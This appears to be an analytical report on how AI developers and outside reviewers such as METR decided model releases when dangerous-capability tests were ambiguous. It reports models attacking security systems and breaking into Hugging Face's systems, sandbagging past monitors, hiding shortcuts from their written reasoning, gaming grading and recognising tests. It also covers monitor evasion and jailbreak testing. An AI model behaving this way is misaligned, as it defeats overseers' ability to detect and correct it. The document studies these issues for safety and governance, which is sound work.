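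Like the safety margins that Bova and colleagues analysed, this one depends on sensitive tests and a wide enough gap. If the margin is right, Google can start preparing without knowing whether a model has reached the critical level. Once a model has reached that level, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The framework doesn't specify who sits on that body, so outsiders can't easily judge how independent it is of the people selling the model.

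Four other companies published frameworks in 2025 that answer the same questions more briefly:

- Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. If it would, and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta stops development. This builds a comparison with existing tools into the threshold itself.
- Amazon undertakes not to deploy a model that exceeds a critical capability threshold without appropriate safeguards. Its evaluators report such results to senior leaders, including the head of the team that built the model.
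- Microsoft starts with a quick test for signs of dangerous capability and follows it with a deeper assessment if needed. Executive officers or their delegates make the decision.
- xAI set numerical limits. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty.

xAI's limits leave the least room for argument about whether a model has passed. But they measure how a model behaves, and their connection to harm is loose. If a model answers 1 restricted question in 20 and each attempt is independent, someone who rephrases a question 14 times has about an even chance of getting an answer. A precise rule can still be a poor one.

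In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 per cent, so companies could have improved considerably by adopting practices already in use. Almost no company had set a quantitative limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. The study graded only what companies had written, so a score may not reflect how careful a company is in practice. It also came before the 2026 changes at Anthropic and OpenAI.

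### What the law adds

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest towards regulating the release decision itself. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, what safety margins they used, and what would invalidate the explanation. They must also describe how they made the decision and whether outsiders had any input. Similar records would have helped investigators after Challenger or the swine flu programme. However, the public may see only a summary, and Meta declined to sign the code.

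California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Anthropic counts such laws among the successes of its original policy because they require what companies had been doing voluntarily.

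Neither state sets a limit on acceptable risk or tells a company what to do when it can't rule out that its model has crossed a threshold. A law that holds companies to their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less, because it is much easier to prove that a company broke a pledge to pause at a certain test score than a pledge to weigh the evidence carefully.

The penalties are also small compared with the sales at stake. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. The EU can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since August 2026, it has also been able to restrict a model's access to the market, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company about to release a valuable model, losing access to the European market is probably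 a more serious threat than a fine.

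## Release decisions AI developers have documented since 2025

Company rules leave much to judgement when test results neither confirm nor rule out that a model is dangerous. Since May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published accounts of how they handled such results, mostly in system cards. Because the companies are describing their own decisions, these accounts are better evidence of what each company decided and the reasons it gave than of whether the decision was right.

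### The first precautionary designations

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had to decide whether the model could substantially help people with an undergraduate science background make or obtain dangerous weapons. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* explains that OpenAI's High threshold covers much the same ability. Each company also has a higher threshold for helping experts develop new kinds of weapon.

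In one trial that Anthropic reported, people who used Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. Nobody carried out the plans, so the trial could not measure how many would have worked. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold above which its policy required stronger safeguards. It said it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not for Opus 4. It released the model with the stronger safeguards.

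OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated its biological capability as High as a precaution. In June, OpenAI had already described the protections and expert testing it was arranging as its models approached that threshold, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

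Neither company gave a probability that its model had crossed the threshold. This mattered little to their decisions, because adding affordable safeguards to a model on the developer's own servers is sensible whether the probability is 5 or 50 per cent.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the sabotage report

By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded, largely from a survey of 16 of its staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a different threshold, for automated AI research. But it wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so was becoming more subjective.

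If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report on every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February. Anthropic therefore did similar work without having to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold, and it had made the commitment before it knew how Opus 4.6 would perform.

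This approach is a good way to handle an imprecise result when the precaution is easy to take, but it would be much harder to follow if the precaution were a six-month delay. A report also makes a model safer only if somebody acts on its findings.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. In *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz argues that general access would have given attackers a supply of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. He contrasts this with GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first withheld because its possible effects were unknown, and that turned out to be harmless.

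The restriction did less to reduce the risk that the model would cause harm on its own initiative, because Anthropic's staff were already using it heavily. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated that risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It argued for this rating partly on the grounds that earlier models had shown no sign of consistently pursuing dangerous goals and that Anthropic had built this one in a broadly similar way. But the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases, so the company gave this argument less weight than before.

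Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think they posed significant risks for this model, but it wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. The "very low" rating therefore depends partly on this model's limited capabilities and may not hold for its successors.

Two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that blocked risky requests. It gave vetted users a version with fewer restrictions, Claude Mythos 5. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). On 12 June, within days of the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both versions after a US government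 export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic later restored public access. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the episode showed how little infrastructure exists for making such decisions deliberately and explaining them. SecureBio expects an improvised response to be more dangerous in biology, where the risk is harder to observe and measure than in cybersecurity.

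### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

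OpenAI based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal test results, and published no scores. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios reports that OpenAI had told the White House it planned to delay the release.

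OpenAI soon expanded the pause, partly because its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. On 18 August it disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the models it covered by roughly 20 per cent. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

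Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but in its post that day OpenAI said only that the model "may" meet the Critical threshold. In 1976, the US health secretary similarly described a flu pandemic as certain when his experts had called it possible.

On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra had met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and the system card published two days later describe three main kinds of evidence.

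The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated the score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

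OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it could not have remembered them from published accounts.

In the expert trials, OpenAI's specialists asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

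This evidence is strong, but it does not quite meet the definition, which requires success against "many" well-protected systems. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

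Seven failures are weak evidence of inability. If the seven challenges are about equally hard, the formula given earlier for repeated failures allows a success rate of up to 35 per cent. Irregular also cut the model off from the internet, while OpenAI's own trials gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI made the better choice by treating the threshold as met, although it could have used Irregular's result to argue that Astra fell short. A false alarm would have caused some delay and blocked some requests, while a missed danger could have left a very capable tool for attackers with weaker protection.

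### Deciding that Astra's safeguards were good enough

When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, it also judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The decision to release the model therefore depended on the safeguards. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, and outsiders learned of its judgement about the safeguards only two days before the release.

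OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to vetted defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to build a demonstration attack under ordinary access and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, the programme for vetted defenders. Ordinary users and vetted defenders could both get help finding and fixing flaws, although OpenAI warned that the filters would sometimes block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also hinder some businesses and agencies trying to protect their systems.

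Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of hacking prompts designed to get past refusals, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers have to catch the prompts Astra does not refuse. Four outside companies looked for serious ways around the whole system and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new workarounds that produced help with attacks, and the company then took steps to block them.

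OpenAI accepts that some general-purpose jailbreaks will probably always exist. It aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding them. Deciding how much effort is enough requires a judgement about acceptable risk, and the public summary of the safeguards doesn't include a figure for the effort required.

The safeguards also had to stop Astra from causing harm when nobody had asked it to. OpenAI built a test for this based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave a model very hard tasks, and the model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

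The evidence on monitoring was less reassuring. OpenAI's monitors check the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Astra can control this reasoning better than its predecessor could. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it could do so.

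OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing, in experiments designed to push it to evade monitoring. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from such experiments, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. This ability still weakens any conclusion that rests on a low score, such as OpenAI's finding that Astra had not reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. It does not weaken the finding on hacking, because a model cannot fake a successful attack by trying less hard.

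For biology, OpenAI "precautionarily treated" Astra as High, as it had ChatGPT agent. Astra scored above OpenAI's warning threshold on three of four tests, although two of those three may be saturated. Only one of the three results depended on counting refusals as successes, which OpenAI did to get an upper estimate. On that test, which covered practical laboratory knowledge, the adjustment raised Astra's score from 63 to 90 per cent, above the 80 per cent threshold.

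### Anthropic and the novel-weapons threshold

From June to November 2026, Anthropic repeatedly found that its models had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two biological and chemical thresholds. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

Anthropic reworded this threshold in May to "better track the threat model of concern", about two weeks before it released Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz considers replacing scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. For instance, a model that made many ordinary scientists much faster might not count. He also expects that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some other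 way to ignore the event.

Anthropic became less confident in its findings. For Claude Mythos 5 in June, it called its conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1 in September, it held the same conclusion "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports mixed evidence about the model's capabilities. The model performed very well on the automated tests, matching the best of 57 leading American specialists at analysing and designing RNA sequences. In a planning exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, biologists worked in teams with people experienced in using AI models. Teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably tell their work apart.

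Experts who tried to develop dangerous scenarios with the model gave it lower marks. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

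Anthropic based its conclusion on weaknesses it considered disqualifying. The model rarely produced new ideas, accepted weak framings of a problem, sometimes misrepresented earlier research, and made overconfident plans. The experts had mostly used an earlier version with its refusals removed, in which these faults may have been worse than in the finished model. Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence.

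An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably had not crossed the threshold. But it criticises Anthropic for relying on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts and for disclosing no independent check of the biological and chemical findings. It also estimates that the human participants in the RNA task had resources costing 2 to 10 times as much as those given to the model, so more computing time might have raised the model's score.

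Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from another planning exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but asks what result would have shown otherwise. He doubts that this way of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

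### The lopsided burden of proof

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that thresholds like CB-2 favour a finding of "not crossed". A company can reach that finding by pointing to one step in making a weapon where evidence of the model's help is missing or uncertain. Showing that the model has crossed the threshold requires evidence that it could help with nearly every step, and the company cannot ethically test the whole process. The essay stresses that findings can be skewed in this way even when a company acts in good faith.

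An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a project has six steps, and evaluators put the chance that the model can provide the necessary help with each step at 90 per cent. If the steps are independent, the chance that it can help with all six is

0.9⁶ ≈ 53 per cent

A company that required near-proof of every step would report that the model had not crossed the threshold, although the model probably had. With a decision threshold of 1 per cent, the same estimate would be a very strong reason for precautions.

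The model's inability to do one step can still be reassuring if the attackers couldn't do it either, because their weapons project would then fail. But Anthropic's threshold assumes a well-resourced team, which might supply the ideas the model lacks and use the model for everything else. Anthropic's best reply is that its experts found errors throughout the model's work, including some that take considerable expertise to catch, so a team without that expertise would not know which parts to replace.

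Anthropic judged that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had crossed the CB-2 threshold, but it still placed wider restrictions on biological research in their public versions than in weaker models such as Claude Opus 5. This gave the public more protection than the finding alone required.

This answers much of the practical worry, but Anthropic chose those safeguards at its own discretion, so it could relax them without announcing that any threshold had changed. The essay proposes intermediate warning levels, set in advance, that would trigger protections when a model removes particular obstacles. These levels could use measurements that companies already collect, such as how long a task takes or how much human correction the model needs. The estimate for Mythos 5.2 is of this kind, so Anthropic could have announced beforehand that, say, 10 working days of saved effort would require wider safeguards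 and 30 would require an outside review.

OpenAI's decision on Astra shows that the bias is not inevitable. The company judged that the model had met that threshold without proof that it could successfully attack many fully hardened systems. It helped that OpenAI could test Astra on real software in a laboratory, whereas nobody can safely run such a test with a biological weapon. The burden of proof is therefore most lopsided where the most direct test cannot be done safely, and warning levels based on partial evidence would help most in those cases.

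Anthropic handled ambiguous results for Mythos 5.1 in different ways. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of the model without refusals scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people. Those are fair objections, but the biology tests behind the precautionary designations were also partly saturated and relied on stand-ins. Anthropic does not explain in the card's summary why doubt led to a precautionary designation in biology but not in harmful manipulation.

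### Anthropic's AI research threshold

In September Anthropic gave two reasons for concluding that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Its staff had used the model extensively and did not find it close to replacing them, especially the more senior researchers. Anthropic's internal measures also did not show that AI had doubled the company's pace of progress for a sustained period.

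Outsiders could check little of this. Anthropic had stopped running its automated research tests because recent models had exceeded the best human scores on many of them, and had removed many of the internal measures from the public version of its August risk report. Anthropic had also expressed less confidence in that report than in earlier ones, partly because of early signs that progress might be speeding up.

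In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, a day after saying that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Anthropic made the declaration in an amended securities filing, basing it on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks the finding for Mythos 5.2 was wrong, citing METR's estimate that AI had already nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic.

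Both statements can be true, because the system card describes a released model and the filing describes where the company is heading. But someone who read only the system card would have been much less worried than someone who read only the filing. The documents have different purposes. A company can be liable for misleading investors about a foreseeable risk, so its lawyers have a reason to disclose a threshold it expects to cross. A system card, by contrast, accompanies a product on the day it goes on sale.

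Outsiders can hardly check a finding based on expected progress unless the company attaches a date and a probability to it.

### Gemini 4 Argon and what models leave unsaid

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) adds evidence about how far developers can trust a model's written reasoning. In one training run, Google accidentally penalised a model for taking shortcuts that it mentioned in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

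Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought it was behaving much better, and Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. In tests designed to tempt Gemini 4 Argon into sabotaging safety monitoring, Google found no sabotage, although in rare cases during training the model tried to game its grading. A finding of no sabotage is more convincing when the developer has also checked the model's actions and can show that training has not taught the model to hide its reasons.

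### What the public records leave out

| Case | Main evidence | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Trial of weapons planning | Could not clearly rule out the threshold | Released with stronger safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence of help to novices | Treated as High | Released with stronger safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mainly a staff survey | AI research threshold not crossed, but harder to rule out | Released, with a sabotage risk report |
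| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Large gain in hacking ability | Too risky for general access | Selected organisations only |
| Astra, August 2026 | Early tests and expert assessments | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Paused work that lacked stronger controls |
| Astra, September 2026 | Benchmarks and expert trials | Critical, with sufficient safeguards | Released, with the strongest hacking abilities restricted |
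| Claude Mythos 5 to 5.2, June to November 2026 | Expert ratings and planning exercises | Novel-weapons threshold not crossed | Public version with wider safeguards, vetted access to the rest |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold, November 2026 | Expected progress | Met | Disclosed to investors |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Tests designed to tempt it | No sabotage found | No penalties on written reasoning |

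The findings express uncertainty in words, but a reader would need numbers. "With some uncertainty" could mean a 5 per cent or a 40 per cent chance that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold. A 5 per cent chance might justify the safeguards that Anthropic chose, while a 40 per cent chance would be an argument for restricting the model to vetted users.

Developers have disclosed disagreement in only some cases. Anthropic published the first answers to its survey about Opus 4.6 and the chemists' conflicting ratings of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on Astra and that its leadership found the safeguards sufficient, but not whether anyone objected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group was unanimous or narrowly divided.

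In these accounts, the companies also say little about the options they rejected. OpenAI could have given Astra only to vetted organisations for the first few months, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview in April. That would have delayed the benefits to ordinary users but given defenders a longer head start. OpenAI may have had good reasons for releasing more widely. Perhaps it was confident in its filters, or rivals were already selling similar models. Without a comparison of the two options, outsiders cannot tell which consideration led to its decision.

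When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out Critical capability, it could easily have published how likely it thought further tests were to confirm it. The result was known within four weeks. Unlike forecasts of catastrophe, which may never be checked, forecasts of test results can be compared with what happened, and a series of them would show whether a company's "cannot rule out" usually means a 10 per cent chance or a 90 per cent chance.

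## What outside reviewers found when they checked these decisions

METR has repeatedly checked Anthropic's reasoning since 2025, often using non-public evidence. In four of these reviews, published between October 2025 and November 2026, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It found Anthropic's evidence about misalignment mostly adequate in the first review but far from adequate a year later, when the models were much more capable.

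### The pilot report on sabotage

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues presented a practice version of the safety argument that Anthropic expected to need for later models. They concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. They based this conclusion on three claims: the model was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably cover its tracks during such tasks, and it probably had no stable dangerous goals.

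The reviewers were Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR. Anthropic had released Opus 4 five months earlier, and Anthropic (2025) stated that its policy did not yet require such a report. The reviewers could therefore improve the argument but not affect the release.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes ten weeks of work, during which METR read the unredacted report and some of the internal evidence behind it. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its argument depended on, including that training had not taught the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

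That correction matters because Anthropic's monitors read the model's reasoning for signs of trouble, and such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. METR would not have found the mistake by reading the report alone.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Two of the remaining significant issues were that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, or recognise a test, without reasoning about it in writing. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be to carry out some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of a later model. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 had very limited capabilities. The internal team also agreed that the risk was low, and it too had doubts about some of the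 argument and evidence.

The report's conclusions did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two newer models that Anthropic had by the time the report came out. Both had shown signs of recognising tests, which Anthropic called a warning that models might soon be able to undermine its alignment assessments. METR's main disagreement with the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which it reviewed in March 2026, was over the same concern (METR, 2026).

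### Misalignment in the August 2026 report

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Two months later METR assessed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models could not yet do enough damage, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

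Anthropic argued that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was "very unlikely" for four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it had trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It judged that each reason alone made such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

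Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent probability of hidden misalignment (odds of 1 to 4), and each of the four reasons cuts the odds to a third of their previous value. If the reasons are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 324, or about 0.3 per cent. If all four rely on the same tests to detect bad behaviour, they count as only one reason, and the probability is still about 8 per cent. If models recognise tests, as some reviewers suspect, several of the reasons could fail together.

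Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Even so, some examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. By then it had already released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

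### A speed-up of about two

METR had much more access for its November work on automated AI research. It read the private version of the August report and a large amount of other internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that this was the judgement of most of the METR staff involved.

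The figure matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that progress had sped up significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

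Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2, which would be good for a quantity this vague, there would be about a 44 per cent chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's public wording sounds as if it had ruled out a doubling, but its private wording indicates that it could not. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a biological threshold, it released the model with the stronger safeguards.

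METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning, meant to be reached while the risk is still low. But the warning helps only if the company acknowledges it in time. Anthropic declared the threshold met within days of METR's review, three months after the report that gave the lower figure.

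### What the redactions hid

In 2025 Anthropic removed only small passages from the public version of its pilot report and marked each removal. METR compared the public version with the full one and judged the removals reasonable. The only removed information that affected METR's assessment was estimates of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and details of how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differed. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in the public version what kind of information it had withheld.

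In November 2026 Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot judge whether METR interpreted it well. This matters because METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

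Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field is not ready for private checking of this kind. An auditor can confirm a company's accounts without publishing them because accountants have agreed how to keep accounts. There is no agreed method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and Cotra thinks such standards cannot develop while outsiders have to trust opaque judgements.

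Anthropic's reason for secrecy has some merit, since publishing how to speed up AI research could increase the danger that the review was meant to measure. But that reason applies mainly to technical details, and a company could often publish an estimate and its margin of error without them. In August, Anthropic could have published its central estimate of the speed-up, and its doubts about that estimate, without revealing how to reproduce the speed-up.

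### Access, timing and independence

| METR's review | What METR could use | When | Agreed | Disputed or could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal evidence, answers from staff | Five months after Opus 4's release | Sabotage risk was low | Whether the model could hide bad goals without written reasoning |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | The model itself, a little information from Anthropic | Before release | Not applicable | An upper limit on the model's abilities |
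| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal version of the risk report | Two months after the risk report | Risk was low | Whether the evidence could rule out misalignment |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Private risk report, extensive internal data | Nearly three months after the risk report | Risk was low | Whether the threshold was still uncrossed |

The errors that reviewers can find depend on their access. Reviewers who can only read a company's report can find gaps in its reasoning, but will seldom find a false statement or an omission. Those who can only use the model can show what it can do, but not how the company trained it or whether the monitoring works.

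An invented example shows how much the value of a favourable review depends on the reviewers' access. Suppose that 10 in every 100 risk reports contain a serious hidden error. If reviewers who only read the reports find a fifth of these errors, 98 reports will pass, and 8 of them will still be seriously wrong. If reviewers with deep access find four-fifths, 92 reports will pass, and 2 of them will be seriously wrong. Approval therefore lowers the chance of a serious error from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent in the first case and to about 2 per cent in the second.

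Even good access can leave large gaps in what reviewers can verify. During the pilot review, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to its checklist, to find out whether they would give the same ones. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it managed to interview only one volunteer. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's computing estimates.

Reviews that come early enough to influence a release tend to be hurried. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's poor choices in a more open-ended research task and partly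 on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. A developer could use that opinion when deciding whether to release a model, but it is much weaker evidence than a clear failure on a test.

Reviewers also need to know what a company used its argument for. In 2026, outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) could not tell whether the case had informed the release decision. If a company writes its safety case after deciding to release a model, a reviewer who finds a flaw in the case learns little about why the company released the model. A dated note of who had read the case before approving the release would show whether it informed the decision.

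*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks independence because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

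METR's two later reviews weaken this criticism but do not refute it. In them, METR publicly called one part of Anthropic's case far from adequate and contradicted the impression given by another. But METR also agreed both times that the risk was low, and an overly friendly reviewer might have said so even if it wasn't. A second opinion from people outside the same social circle would help show whether friendliness affected METR's conclusion. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, which should make errors easier to find but will also bring the two groups closer together.

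### Classifiers that were switched off

Anthropic itself corrected one of its earlier findings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that classifiers meant to catch requests for help with biological weapons had been off for some of its contractors' use of the models, reportedly about 133 million exchanges, and that Anthropic had not noticed the gap for eleven months. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

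This error was in the safeguards that were meant to make up for imprecise capability tests. A small gap can greatly weaken a good filter. If a classifier stops 95 per cent of the dangerous requests it screens but is off for a tenth of all dangerous requests, 14.5 per cent get through instead of 5 per cent. The real effect was probably smaller, because contractors are fewer than public users and easier to identify, but Anthropic had not allowed for the gap at all in its earlier rating.

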